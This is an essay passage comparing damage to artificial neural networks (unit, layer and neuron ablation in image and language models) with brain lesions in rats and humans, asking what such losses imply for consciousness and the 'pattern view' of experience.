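In an artificial network, an experimenter can remove any unit and know that nothing else has changed. Such experiments measure only performance, not experience.

In *Geometric algorithms for predicting resilience and recovering damage in neural networks*, Raghavan, Li and Thomson (2020) deleted units from two image-classifying networks. One recognised handwritten digits using a single layer of 400 hidden units, and losing 80% of them reduced its performance by only about 10%. The other, a deeper network that sorted photographs into ten categories, could lose about 60% of the units in any one layer with no loss of accuracy. In both networks, performance collapsed when deletions went beyond these levels.

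They also changed the weights of the photograph network slightly without deleting anything. Random changes of a fixed total size left its accuracy, normally 91%, between 88% and 91%. A carefully chosen change of the same size reduced it to 13%, hardly better than guessing, and made the network classify most of the pictures as cars.

A network's weights can be treated together as a single point in a space with a very large number of dimensions. Raghavan and colleagues found that fewer than one in 10,000 directions in this space were dangerous to move in. If exactly one in 10,000 were dangerous, a random change would have on average only a ten-thousandth of its squared length along the dangerous directions, while a targeted change of the same size could lie entirely along them. Damage is roughly proportional to the squared length along those directions, so the targeted change would do about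 10,000 times as much harm.

It is difficult to tell which units matter by looking at what they respond to. In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues deleted units from image classifiers and found that units that responded selectively to one category, such as cats, were no more important to performance than others. They also found that networks that had memorised their training examples were more easily damaged than networks that had learned patterns that generalise.

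### Two networks that add in the same way

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) compared networks that use the same method to perform a task but have different numbers of neurons. The task was addition on a clock face with 31 hours, where 25 + 10 equals 4. Networks trained on it learn to treat each number as an angle and add the angles.

Ordinary training weakens the connections of neurons that receive little of the learning signal, so the trained network relies mostly on some of its neurons. Sager and colleagues also trained a version in which every neuron received an equally strong signal. To estimate how many neurons each network used, they added up the strengths of the neurons' outgoing connections, squared the total and divided it by the sum of the squared strengths. Four neurons with strengths of 1, 1, 0 and 0 count as two. By this measure, the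 ordinary network used about 154 of the 256 neurons in its first layer, and the equalised one used 254. The ordinary network was 99.8% accurate, and the equalised one was 97.6% accurate.

| Test | Concentrated network | Distributed network |
|---|---|---|
| Score for removing random neurons | 0.674 | 0.770 |
| Score for removing the most strongly connected neurons first | 0.332 | 0.581 |
| Neurons lost before accuracy falls below half, always taking the most damaging next | 23 | 61 |
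| Share of neurons that can go, weakest first, with accuracy still above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Rounds of training needed to learn subtraction | 640 | 1,540 |

The scores summarise accuracy as the share of neurons lost rises from 0 to 80%, and a network that stayed perfectly accurate throughout would score 1. The distributed network scored higher than the concentrated one when the losses were random, and by a larger margin when they were targeted. But the concentrated network could lose far more neurons when the weakest went first, because it hardly used them.

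Without those little-used neurons, the concentrated network still added just as well but took nearly twice as long to learn subtraction (1,204 rounds instead of 652). Testing only addition would not have revealed this effect.

At a higher level of description, the two networks have the same pattern, since both add numbers by adding angles. But they can withstand different amounts of damage, because the same procedure can depend on many neurons or on fewer. Anyone who holds the pattern view should take this difference into account.

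### Removing layers from language models

Large language models predict the next word or part of a word by passing text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy without retraining.

The main reason is probably how the layers are connected. Each layer adds its result to a running total that passes through the whole stack:

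xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + cᵢ

Here xᵢ is the total that reaches layer *i*, and cᵢ is what the layer adds. Deleting the layer removes cᵢ, but xᵢ still reaches the next layer. A network without this bypass is like a chain of translators who each read only the language the previous one writes in, so the chain breaks if anyone is missing. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) notes that image networks tolerate the loss of layers only if they have this kind of bypass. In the language model it tested, removing any single layer except the first made almost no difference.

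Later work confirms how much the first layers can matter. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) examined several deep language models and reports that removing one of the first few layers can push perplexity, the usual measure of such damage, above 10,000. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens.

There is no general rule about which of the other layers are safe to remove. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) found that these vision models could skip many early layers, although research on language models has more often found redundancy in the middle and late ones. LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in a whole text gradually instead of writing it in order, can also skip early layers. According to *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026), it kept 94% of its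 score on a maths test without eight of its layers when the removal method avoided taking out neighbouring layers, but only 40% when the method could remove neighbours.

*Six Layers Less* (2026) identified six layers that the speech recognition model Whisper could do without, then looked for a seventh. The least harmful choice left a gap of five layers in a row, which suggests that one large gap may do less damage than several small ones. Even so, removing all seven layers did 2.6 times as much damage as removing six. Someone who had tested only the first six might have expected removing the seventh to do little harm.

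### A few neurons that a model cannot lose

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found much smaller weak points. They added noise to a model's input, ranked its neurons by how much their activity changed, then silenced them one after another, starting with those that changed most. All 21 models they tested collapsed after losing between 3 and 45 neurons. One of the largest, Qwen2.5-72B, has more than 1.1 billion neurons by their count. Losing three of them raised its perplexity from about 10 to 22,400, and its scores on all seven tests of knowledge and reasoning fell to zero.

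Silencing up to 1,000 random neurons in three of the largest models reduced performance only gradually. The chance that 1,000 neurons picked at random from 1.1 billion will include a particular three is less than one in a billion billion. Random deletion would therefore almost certainly miss a weakness that appears only when those three are lost, even if repeated many times.

Removing neurons one at a time might not reveal that a group of them is critical, because each can look dispensable while the others are still there. In the language model Llama-3.2-1B, four neurons turned out to be critical. Silencing any one of them raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and silencing any three raised it to at most 24.9, but silencing all four raised it to almost 1.6 million. Picking tokens at random from the model's vocabulary would give a perplexity of only about 128,000.

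Qin and colleagues think the critical neurons form a tightly connected circuit that can partly compensate until too much of it is gone. Most of these neurons were in the first or last layers, where a layer adds its output to the running total. All later layers use that total, so an error in it can spread a long way. The collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision, so rounding is unlikely to be the cause. The neurons could still be carrying unusually large values that later layers rely on, but the exact cause is unclear.

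Models also differ in how fragile they are. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) examined models that answer questions about images. Losing five neurons made LLaVA-1.5-7b stop producing text, but InstructBLIP, a model of similar size, stopped only after losing at least 1,200.

### Compensation that was there before the loss

When researchers remove part of a language model, later parts often appear to compensate, an effect called self-repair. This resembles the takeover of function that a defender of the pattern view needs, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it has a simpler explanation.

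They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons were responsible for more than half of the margin by which it preferred the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues did not simply delete this signal. They set it to different strengths, λ, where +1 was its normal value, 0 was halfway between its values for the true and false versions of a statement, and −1 was its value for the opposite version. Then they measured how much other neurons contributed to the right answer. Over this range, the contribution of a neuron *r* roughly followed a straight line:

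*E*ᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

Suppose, with invented figures, that ownᵣ is 1 and γᵣ is −3. The neuron contributes −2 when the main signal is at full strength, which counts against the right answer, and +1 when the signal drops to 0. The neuron was offsetting the signal all along, and its contribution rises only because there is no longer a signal to offset. Someone who compared only these two measurements might think that the neuron had begun to compensate for the loss, even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

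Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to neurons' contributions at three signal strengths and used them to predict the contributions at two others, with a typical error of 9% of each neuron's range. If the neurons switched on only in an emergency, their contributions would stay level until the signal fell far enough and then jump. Of 81 neurons and similar components, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. The team chose these components because they affect words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may differ elsewhere, and the main experiments used a single task. Still, the result shows that output can partly recover without any part taking over the lost one's job.

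This kind of opposition may be normal in many language models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer just added. When a layer's contribution gets stronger, so does the correction. This could help explain why deleting a layer often does so little damage, since the next layer would have undone some of its work anyway. It can't explain every case of self-repair, because Ahmad and colleagues found components that counteract a signal in GPT-2, which doesn't show this pattern between layers.

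### Lesioned models and aphasia

Damaged networks can also make the same kinds of mistakes as patients. In 1991, Geoffrey Hinton and the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice trained a small network to map a word's spelling to its meaning, and damaged it in different places. Like people with a reading disorder called deep dyslexia, it confused words that looked alike, such as "cat" and "cot", and words with related meanings, such as "cat" and "dog". It made both kinds of error wherever it was damaged. The network settled into stored meanings much as a Hopfield network settles into stored patterns, so damage could make it settle into the wrong meaning.

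Researchers now do similar experiments with language models, usually to imitate aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and with little grammar, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) reproduced both patterns by disabling selected experts, the specialised subnetworks that made up its model. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) compared targeted damage with random damage of the same size. Disturbing parts linked to one type of aphasia caused more systematic and more patient-like problems than random damage did, and the problems grew as the damage spread.

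*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) tested whether damaging a model could reproduce the picture-naming errors of individual stroke survivors. For many patients, some form of damage produced the same mix of errors. This didn't work for patients who mostly say a similar-sounding word, such as "mat" for "cat", because the model rarely made that error. If researchers can try many different lesions, some are likely to fit a given patient, which weakens a match as evidence that the model and brain work alike. A match also doesn't show what losing words is like for the patient, who may know exactly what is in the picture but be unable to say it.

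## What brain damage removes and what it spares

In the 1920s, Karl Lashley taught rats to run mazes, removed part of each rat's cortex, and tested whether the rats still knew the way. *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?* describes one such test on 19 rats, which had lost between 14% and 50% of the cortex. Lashley never found a single spot in the cortex that held the memory of a maze. If there had been one, only the rats that lost it should have forgotten the maze.

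W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* sets out two principles that Lashley drew from his experiments. Equipotentiality meant that any intact part of the cortex could take over memory functions that other parts had lost. Mass action meant that a complex performance suffered in proportion to the amount of tissue lost. According to *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche*, Lashley speculated that slicing off the cortex, turning it through 180 degrees and letting the cut fibres join up at random would have very little effect on behaviour. If he was right, brain damage degrades memory gradually, much as losing pixels degrades the speckled E.

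### What the mazes showed

Lashley's early experiments used few animals for each comparison, so he repeated the work on a larger scale. In *Studies of cerebral function in learning*, Lashley and Wiley compared 127 rats with cortical damage and 60 without. Each rat learned one of four mazes, with 4, 8, 12 or 16 blind alleys, and nearly all then learned a fifth maze with eight. Electrical contacts in the floor counted the errors, and the researchers mapped each lesion without knowing how that rat had done.

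| Cortex destroyed | Average errors in learning the fifth maze |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| Less than 10% | 53 |
| 10–19% | 143 |
| 20–29% | 293 |
| 30–39% | 449 |

The curve that fitted these errors best was

E = 38.39 × e^(0.0698L)

where L is the percentage of the cortex destroyed. On this curve, errors double with each further 10% of the cortex. Performance degraded gracefully, in the sense that it didn't collapse at some critical point, but it also degraded fast. A rat that had lost 30% of its cortex made about eight times as many errors as an intact rat, whereas a capital E that has lost 30% of its pixels at random is hardly any harder to read.

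The averages also hide large differences between rats. Rats 104 and 105 had each lost about a fifth of the cortex. In the fifth maze, rat 104 made 468 errors after its first run, while rat 105 made nine, fewer than the average intact rat. Rat 104's damage was mostly in the visual cortex, and rat 105's was mostly in the auditory cortex. Lashley and Wiley also compared groups of rats whose damage was mostly in one area and averaged about 16% of the cortex. The motor, visual and touch groups averaged between 154 and 173 errors, but the auditory group averaged only 92. They concluded that damage anywhere slowed learning, but that their data could not show whether all areas were exactly equivalent.

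Lashley never claimed that every ability worked like this. In 22 earlier measurements that he and Wiley listed, the correlation between lesion size and loss of performance was above 0.5 in 13 and below 0.1 in 6. Pattern vision was among those 6, because it depended on whether the rat had lost a critical area.

Performance depended on critical areas of cortex even in the maze that gave the principles their best support. Thomas and Weir (1975), in *The effects of lesions in the frontal or posterior association cortex*, taught 22 rats Lashley's hardest maze and then operated. Rats that lost 5% to 10% of the cortex in a parietal area, towards the top of the brain, made more errors after surgery than before, but rats that lost a similar amount at the front tip of the brain did not. The impairment was small, so an experiment that compared much larger lesions could easily have missed it.

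### Many local memories can look like one spread-out memory

A rat can find its way through a maze by smell, touch, hearing and sight, and by remembering its turns. Suppose it relies on 20 separate memories, such as a draught at one corner and a rough plank at another, each stored in a different 5% of the cortex. A lesion that destroys 20% of the cortex will erase four of these memories, and a 40% lesion will erase eight. Errors will rise with the size of the lesion and depend very little on its position, even though each memory is stored in a single place. Lashley found this same pattern, so his results cannot distinguish one memory spread across the cortex from many local ones.

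The psychologist Walter Hunter raised an early objection of this kind, arguing that nobody had shown the maze habit to be independent of the senses (recounted in Pickett, 1952). Lashley answered in 1943 with rats that were already blind when they learned the maze. They still lost the habit when he removed their visual cortex, so it must have been doing more than supplying visual cues. That is a good reply to the simplest version of the objection, but the visual cortex could still have had a specific job that does not need working eyes, such as keeping track of places. In his own notes, quoted in *The Influence of “Background Theories*, Lashley called the maze habit "an extremely complex thing".

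Lashley's conclusion also became narrower over time. According to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), his view in 1950 was that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex, which is compatible with a good deal of specialisation between areas. *Contextual memory engrams, and the neuromodulatory influence of the locus coeruleus* argues that he failed to see that brain regions can be highly specific even when several pathways lead to the same result. On this account, his rats' brains had degeneracy as well as, or instead of, redundancy.

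The lesson for the pattern view is that a smooth decline in a total score can consist of many sudden and complete losses. A rat that made 50% more errors may have forgotten the draught entirely and remembered the plank as well as ever, rather than remembering the whole maze slightly less clearly.

### Small lesions with specific effects

In people, a small lesion can almost abolish one ability and leave the others nearly intact. In 1953, the surgeon William Scoville treated Henry Molaison, long known only as H.M., for severe epilepsy by removing the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus on each side. Molaison had fewer seizures afterwards but could no longer form lasting memories of facts or events. He could hold a conversation, and his IQ was above average, but he would not recognize a visitor who had left the room for a few minutes. The psychologist Brenda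 Milner found that he could still learn a skill. Over three days he became much better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though each day he did not remember having tried it before.

Molaison lost one kind of learning but kept another. Under mass action, losing so little tissue would have made him slightly worse at many things. He also remembered much of his childhood, so the missing tissue was needed to make new memories but was not the only place that stored old ones.

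Damage to the underside of the brain, where the occipital and temporal lobes meet, can leave people unable to recognise faces, although they still know their friends by voice. In 1993, Jane McNeil and Elizabeth Warrington described a man with this disorder who took up sheep farming and learned to recognise many of his sheep, but still couldn't recognise people's faces. In 1983, Josef Zihl and his colleagues described a woman who could no longer see movement after damage to both sides of her brain, but could still see colours and recognise objects. She found it hard to pour tea because the stream looked frozen and she couldn't see the level rising in the cup. In the street, a car would seem far away and then suddenly close.

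Damage to the primary visual cortex comes closest to deleting pixels from an image, though it removes a block of them rather than scattered dots. This area is the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, and it contains a map of the visual field. A small lesion causes a small blind patch at the matching place in what both eyes see, and destroying the area on one side of the brain removes sight in the opposite half of the field. Some patients can still respond to things in the blind part that they say they don't see, which is called blindsight.

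These patients are better evidence about experience than rats in a maze because they can describe what has changed. They rarely report that everything has become weaker. The woman who couldn't see movement still saw the tea. In Bayne's terms, she had lost specific contents while her background state was normal. A proponent of the pattern view can fairly say that her experience as a whole survived, as long as this doesn't mean that nothing was missing.

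### Thresholds and speed

Some functions show no obvious loss until the damage is extensive. In Parkinson's disease, neurons in a part of the midbrain called the substantia nigra gradually die. These neurons supply dopamine, a signalling chemical involved in movement. In a 2010 review, Hsiao-Chun Cheng, Christina Ulane and Robert Burke estimated that by the time stiffness, slowness and tremor appear, about 30% of the cell bodies have been lost, along with more than half of the endings where the neurons release dopamine. Textbooks often say that 70% or 80% of the neurons have gone by then, but those figures fit dopamine levels better than they fit numbers of dead cells.

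In Parkinson's disease, the surviving neurons can make and release more dopamine, and the cells that receive it can become more sensitive. Both changes keep the signal near its usual strength until they reach their limits. Movement therefore stays steady as neurons die and then worsens, whereas in Lashley's rats even small lesions impaired performance. Someone who still moves normally can have very little reserve left. How much loss it takes to produce a noticeable problem also depends on what is tested. Many people with Parkinson's lose their sense of smell or start acting out their dreams years before anyone notices a problem with movement.

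The speed of the damage also affects how much function survives. Slow-growing brain tumours can invade areas important for speech or movement while the patient scores close to normal on a standard examination. A stroke in the same place often causes a severe deficit within minutes. In 1969, Donald Stein and his colleagues removed the same tissue from rats in either one operation or two operations some weeks apart. Rats that had one operation did badly on tests of spatial learning, but those that had two did about as well as intact rats. Lashley and Wiley also operated in two stages for their largest lesions, so their curve may understate the effect of sudden damage of that size.

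Sudden damage does more harm than slow damage partly because of its short-term effects. A stroke causes swelling, and distant regions may work poorly for a while because they have lost their usual input. Slow damage also gives the rest of the brain time to learn. In 2010, James Keidel, Stephen Welbourne and Matthew Lambon Ralph compared sudden and gradual damage in an artificial network. Sudden damage caused a lasting impairment, but gradual damage did little harm if the network kept learning as its connections weakened.

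So two brains can lose the same tissue and end up in different conditions, depending on how quickly they lose it. The pixel analogy fails here, because a photograph that loses half its pixels over a year looks the same as one that loses the same half all at once.

### Cognitive reserve

People also differ in how well they cope with the same damage. In 1988, Robert Katzman and his colleagues reported on the brains of 137 nursing home residents. Ten had the tissue changes of Alzheimer's disease but had scored as well on cognitive tests as the best residents without them. Their brains were heavier than average and contained more large neurons.

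Researchers use the term brain reserve for the advantage of having more brain tissue. The psychologist Yaakov Stern uses cognitive reserve for differences in how well people use the tissue they have. Education and demanding work seem to increase cognitive reserve. Stern and his colleagues found that among Alzheimer's patients with equally severe symptoms, the more educated had lower blood flow in the affected regions, which suggests that their disease was more advanced. More educated patients also tend to decline faster after diagnosis.

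Reserve therefore hides damage for a time but does not prevent it. More educated people also tend to have more money, better health care and more familiarity with tests, so some of the apparent protection may come from these advantages. Nearly all of this evidence is based on test scores, which can hide how much effort a person needs to achieve them.

### Telling spare capacity from takeover

A patient can keep or regain an ability in at least three ways. With spare capacity, what remains of the original system is enough. With compensation, the patient gets the same result by another method, such as recognising a friend by voice after forgetting the face. With reorganisation, tissue takes on a job it did not do before. The pattern view is best supported by cases of spare capacity, because the old arrangement remains.

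Brain scans help tell these apart. If the usual regions are active during a task, spare capacity is likely. Activity in a region that healthy people don't use for the task suggests one of the others. But an active region may contribute nothing to the task and be active only because the damaged region no longer inhibits it, much as the opposing neurons in language models changed their contribution without taking over a function.

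Researchers can test whether a brain region contributes to recovered movement by disturbing it briefly. In 2002, Heidi Johansen-Berg and her colleagues studied stroke patients who had regained some use of a weak hand, and who showed unusual activity on the undamaged side of the brain when they moved that hand. A magnetic pulse over a motor area on that side slowed the patients' responses but not those of healthy people. So the patients had come to rely on that area in a way that healthy people did not.

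A second lesion can test whether other tissue has taken over from the part first removed. In 1950, Paul Glees and Jonathan Cole removed the small part of a monkey's motor cortex that controlled the thumb. The monkey recovered from the resulting weakness, and stimulating the tissue next to the gap now moved the thumb. When they removed that tissue as well, the weakness returned, so neighbouring cortex had evidently taken over at least some control of the thumb.

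A second lesion can also reveal that a function survived the first because another structure could support it. Losing the hippocampus on one side usually affects memory much less than Molaison's operation did, because the other side still works. In the 1950s, Wilder Penfield and Brenda Milner were puzzled by a patient known as P.B., whose memory was severely impaired by an operation on the left side alone. After P.B.'s death, an autopsy showed that the right hippocampus had been badly damaged long before the surgery, so P.B. had already been relying on the left one.

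Lashley's experiments with rats also showed that an animal can lose a memory and still be able to learn the task again. Rats with damaged visual cortex learned to choose between light and dark as quickly as intact rats, however large the lesion was. But if they had learned the task before the operation, they lost it, and larger lesions caused greater losses. Other tissue could learn the habit but had not stored a copy of it. Shepherd Franz, who taught Lashley how to operate, had seen something similar in cats. Some forgot how to escape from a box after he damaged their frontal cortex, but quickly relearned it. An investigator who tested these animals only after retraining would have found no deficit and might have concluded that the memory had survived.

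### Hydrocephalus and the "missing" brain

Some people seem to live normally with very little brain. The best-known reports concern hydrocephalus, in which fluid builds up in the brain's inner cavities and presses the tissue outwards against the skull. In 1980, *Science* ran an article on the paediatrician John Lorber titled "Is Your Brain Really Necessary?" One of his patients was a mathematics student at Sheffield with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree. Lorber said scans showed a layer of brain about a millimetre thick instead of the usual several centimetres.

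A scan of this kind can make the loss look larger than it is. If the space inside the skull were a sphere 7 cm in radius, with a rim of tissue 1 cm thick around a ball of fluid, 73% of a slice through the middle would appear black. But the rim would hold 37% of the total volume, because much of a sphere's volume is in its outer layers. The cortex is 2 to 4 mm thick, so such a rim could hold much of it, but not all the fibres beneath it as well. The rim can hold more in a child whose skull has grown to hold the fluid. Slow pressure also stretches and flattens brain tissue before destroying it.

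A 1 mm rim would hold only about 4% of the volume, or roughly 60 cubic centimetres, but the scanners of the 1970s could not reliably measure so thin a layer, especially next to bone. Lorber never published a full study of the student, and admitted that he couldn't say whether the brain weighed 50 grams or 150. The student's degree and IQ are good evidence of ability, but nobody knows how much brain tissue produced it.

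The French office worker whose case Gazzaniga and Queenan retell is better documented. In the original report, published in the *Lancet* in 2007, Lionel Feuillet, Henry Dufour and Jean Pelletier wrote that doctors had treated him for hydrocephalus as a baby and again at 14. He came to hospital at 44 because of mild weakness in his left leg. His IQ was 75, well below average, with a score of 84 on the verbal part and 70 on the rest. So he was affected, even though he had a job and a family. The report included striking scans but no estimate of how many neurons he had or how much tissue was left. It also did not examine what his experience was like, which wasn't necessary for its purpose.

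Both cases show that a brain can change shape enormously, over many years that begin in infancy, and keep enough of its organisation to support an ordinary life. Neither shows that most of a brain can be lost without consequence. They give some support to the claim that organisation matters more than size or position, but very little to the claim that the number of parts hardly matters.

### Parts that were never there

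People born without a cerebellum lack most of the neurons a brain usually has, but an adult who has grown up with one may depend on it. *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness* (Coppola, 2023; published in a journal in 2025) describes a 38-year-old who had hallucinations and uncontrollable bursts of emotion after surgeons removed a tumour from the cerebellum. Other people with cerebellar injuries have problems with planning, working memory and mood.

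Most people also depend on the left temporal lobe to understand language. In 2022, Greta Tuckute, Evelina Fedorenko and their colleagues described a woman, known as EG, who had lacked a left temporal lobe since infancy, probably because of an early stroke. She had an advanced degree and normal language. In the scanner, the right side of her brain responded to sentences in much the same places as the left side does in most people. Her left frontal lobe was intact and responded to hard arithmetic, but it did not respond to language the way it does in most people. Apparently the frontal language area does not develop without the temporal one.

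EG's brain built its language system somewhere else instead of repairing the usual one, and even undamaged tissue on the left took on different functions. An adult who suddenly lost the tissue EG lacks would probably have severe aphasia. Animal research points the same way. *Looking at nerves, seeing the mind* reports that in 1937 the psychologist Yu-Chuan Tsang removed half the cortex from newborn rats, and that the results supported the idea that early damage does far less harm than damage in adulthood.

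The tests of EG measured her language and her brain's responses to it. They show that different brains can develop similar abilities, as functionalists would expect, but they don't show that one person's experience survived the removal of part of the brain.

### Children born with almost no cortex

In hydranencephaly, most of the cortex is missing at birth and fluid fills the space. Doctors have often classified these children as being in a vegetative state, awake but unaware. Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* describes how the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker spent a week in 2004 at Disney World with five families who had such children. He saw the children giggle, play with toys and respond emotionally to what happened around them, and could not believe they felt nothing.

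Coppola describes similar observations by Alan Shewmon and his colleagues, who in 1999 studied four children living with devoted carers. All four had only remnants of cortex, and neurologists had been certain that they would remain in a vegetative state. But the children preferred some kinds of music to others and became anxious with strangers. In a survey of more than 100 carers, 91% said that their child recognised family members, and the same proportion said that their child did not show where they felt pain.

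Carers know children with hydranencephaly better than anyone, but they also have strong reasons to see a smile as a sign of pleasure. Merker and Shewmon observed the children's behaviour and could only infer experience by interpreting it. Merker's critics, such as the philosopher Matthias Michel, argue that the brain does a great deal unconsciously, as in blindsight. These children might similarly respond to a familiar voice without hearing it consciously.

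Blindsight may be a weaker comparison than it seems. In the laboratory, people with blindsight usually guess where a light is or which way it moved when an experimenter asks, while the children reportedly start games and seek out people they know. Still, complicated behaviour can also be unconscious, and nobody knows how much of it would be enough to show that the children are conscious.

Another objection is that most of these children have some cortex left. Coppola replies that the remnants are highly abnormal and may not work. He also found one recent case, a three-year-old girl, in which the radiologist reported no cortex. Clinicians who saw her told Coppola that she was not in a vegetative state and "definitely felt emotions". But in an older case, where the autopsy found no neocortex, the child had been in a vegetative state, yet could learn from reward. The two sides disagree about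 whether such learning shows awareness.

Unusual development can't explain all of the behaviour that remains in children without a cortex, although the deep parts of their brains may take on its work. Coppola reviews decades of work in which rats that lost the whole cortex could still groom, mate and learn simple associations. Rats that had the surgery as adults, after normal brain development, had deficits surprisingly close to those of rats that had it at birth, although the earlier group did better in several ways.

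Primates seem to depend more heavily on the cortex. In 1914, Johann Paul Karplus and Alois Kreidl reported on seven monkeys that survived more than a day after losing both hemispheres in two operations. The monkeys slept and woke, and some cried out when hurt, but only one recovered much of its behaviour. Few people would want to repeat the experiment, partly because the monkeys may have suffered.

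### Small lesions that end consciousness

A very small injury can cause coma even though the loss of a large part of the cortex does not. The clearest example is injury to the upper brainstem. Damage to both sides of the thalamus, which relays signals between the cortex and much of the rest of the brain, is also a recognised cause of coma or severe drowsiness.

The thalamus may matter less to consciousness than the brainstem. Coppola cites a comparison of strokes in which damage to both the brainstem and the thalamus severely altered consciousness, while damage to the thalamus alone had milder effects. In an animal experiment, extensive damage to the thalamus did not cause unconsciousness, but destroying cells in the basal forebrain and in part of the brainstem did.

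Coppola's review compares the cortex, the cerebellum and deeper structures, using scans, electrical stimulation and lesions. Scans do not distinguish them, because activity in all three differs between conscious and unconscious people. Stimulation shows clearer differences. In 67 patients given 1,537 stimulations of the cortex, changes in experience were rare when the electrodes were in the prefrontal or rear central cortex, and much more common when they were in areas devoted to a single sense. Stimulating deep structures has caused sudden depression or intense pleasure, and stimulating the thalamus has roused anaesthetised monkeys.

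Coppola concludes that abnormality anywhere in the brain can change experience, but only damage to the oldest regions seems to abolish it. One child born with almost no frontal lobes had relatively normal emotions, language and memory at age eight, despite poor attention and abstract thinking. Some of 11 patients with damage to one side of the precuneus, a region near the middle of the back of the brain, were confused or unable to recognise themselves, but still conscious.

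The conclusion about the cortex is less secure than the one about the brainstem. According to medical texts, widespread destruction of the cortex causes coma. Coppola points out that the usual causes, such as poisoning or metabolic failure, also affect deeper regions, so these cases don't show what losing the cortex alone would do. That leaves no clear evidence either way about human adults, because the people in the review who kept their experience after cortical damage still had a lot of cortex, and those with almost none had been that way since birth and could not describe anything.

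### Generating consciousness or enabling it

A brainstem lesion can end consciousness either because the brainstem produces it or because the cortex needs the brainstem in order to produce it. Most researchers hold the second view and treat the brainstem as a background condition that keeps the cortex awake. Others, including Merker and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms, think that deep structures produce a basic form of experience themselves. Both sides agree about what happens after a brainstem injury, so more cases of coma won't settle the question.

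Solms argues that concentrating on vision has misled researchers, because vision can clearly happen unconsciously. He thinks they should start with feelings, which he takes to be conscious by nature. On his account, animals have feelings so that they can decide which of their many competing needs, such as food, sleep and safety, comes first. This purpose is plausible, but a critic can accept that deep brain structures rank an animal's needs and still ask whether the ranking is felt. Michel holds that even seeing a dim light would need something like a cortex.

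Merker credits the cortex with everything that makes our world rich, but he thinks the contents it prepares become conscious only lower in the brain. According to Scientific American, supporters of this view think it best explains the unity of experience, because the cortex sends a large amount of information down through a narrow channel, where it becomes a single stream. A narrow channel could explain why a person does one thing at a time, but it is less clear that it explains why experiences occur together. The twelfth of James's men, for example, heard the whole sentence through a narrow channel, and that did not unify the other eleven with him.

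The neuroscientist Anil Seth leans towards the cortex but thinks that neither side has enough evidence. A better test may come from focused ultrasound, which can stimulate deep structures without surgery. Michel and the neurophysiologist Daniel Freeman, who disagree about where consciousness arises, have jointly argued for using it. Michel says he would reconsider if someone who had lost the feeling of pain through cortical damage regained it while a deep structure was stimulated. The stimulation might still be working through the remaining cortex, so the test would be most convincing if scans showed that it had not responded.

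In 1959, John Adametz destroyed the upper part of the brainstem's arousal system in cats. Cats that lost it in one operation became comatose, but cats that lost it in stages stayed awake or soon recovered. The speed of damage can therefore affect wakefulness, and perhaps consciousness. Nearby tissue may have taken over rousing the cortex or, if the brainstem generates experience, generating that experience. The cats' behaviour could not show which.

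The dispute also affects what the pattern view can claim. Soon after a small brainstem injury causes a coma, nearly all the neurons in the cortex are still alive and connected to one another as before. By the pixel analogy, almost nothing is missing. If experience normally arises in the cortex, its pattern must be one of activity, which can stop while the structure that supports it is almost untouched. If experience arises in the brainstem, the pattern may be much smaller than the analogy implies, and a lesion of a few cubic centimetres could remove most of it.

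## Whether people can tell what they have lost

Anyone who looks at the speckled E can see that half its ink is missing, but an injured brain has to detect its own losses, and the injury may have damaged the parts it needs to do so. Similarly, a librarian can discover that a book is missing by finding its card in the catalogue and a gap on the shelf, but not if a fire has destroyed the card and the shelf along with the book.

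A person's report that nothing seems missing is weak evidence if people with damage would often say the same. Suppose half of a group of patients have lost part of their sight, and everyone with normal sight says that it is normal. If 16% of the patients with a loss also say their sight is normal, 14% of all those who report normal sight are wrong. If 62% of them say so, 38% are wrong. Estimates of how many people overlook one common kind of visual loss cover the whole range from 16% to 62%.

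Healthy people often miss changes too. In *Motivating the Unity Thesis*, Bayne describes an experiment in which two cowboys in a picture swapped heads while viewers moved their eyes. More than half the viewers missed the swap, though the experimenters had told them to expect changes. Bayne points out that to notice a change, a viewer must see what is there and also compare it with what was there before. Patients who wonder whether their experience has shrunk must make a similar comparison, using memories that may be years old or themselves damaged.

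### Gaps that nobody sees

Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it. Peli, Goldstein and Jung (2023), in *The Invisibility of Scotomas I*, give its size as about 5° by 7°, wide enough to hide ten full moons side by side. When both eyes are open, each covers the other's blind spot, but people see no hole in their vision even with one eye closed.

A common explanation is that the brain fills in the gap. *Seeing is Believing* (Dennett, 1996) discusses experiments by the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran that suggest what this involves. In one, people stared at a point on a screen of television static that had a small grey square to one side. After about ten seconds, the square seemed to fill with static. When the experimenters then turned the whole screen grey, people saw twinkling dots where the square had been. In another, people looked near a blank area in a page of text.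 The area seemed to fill with print, but they couldn't read any of the letters.

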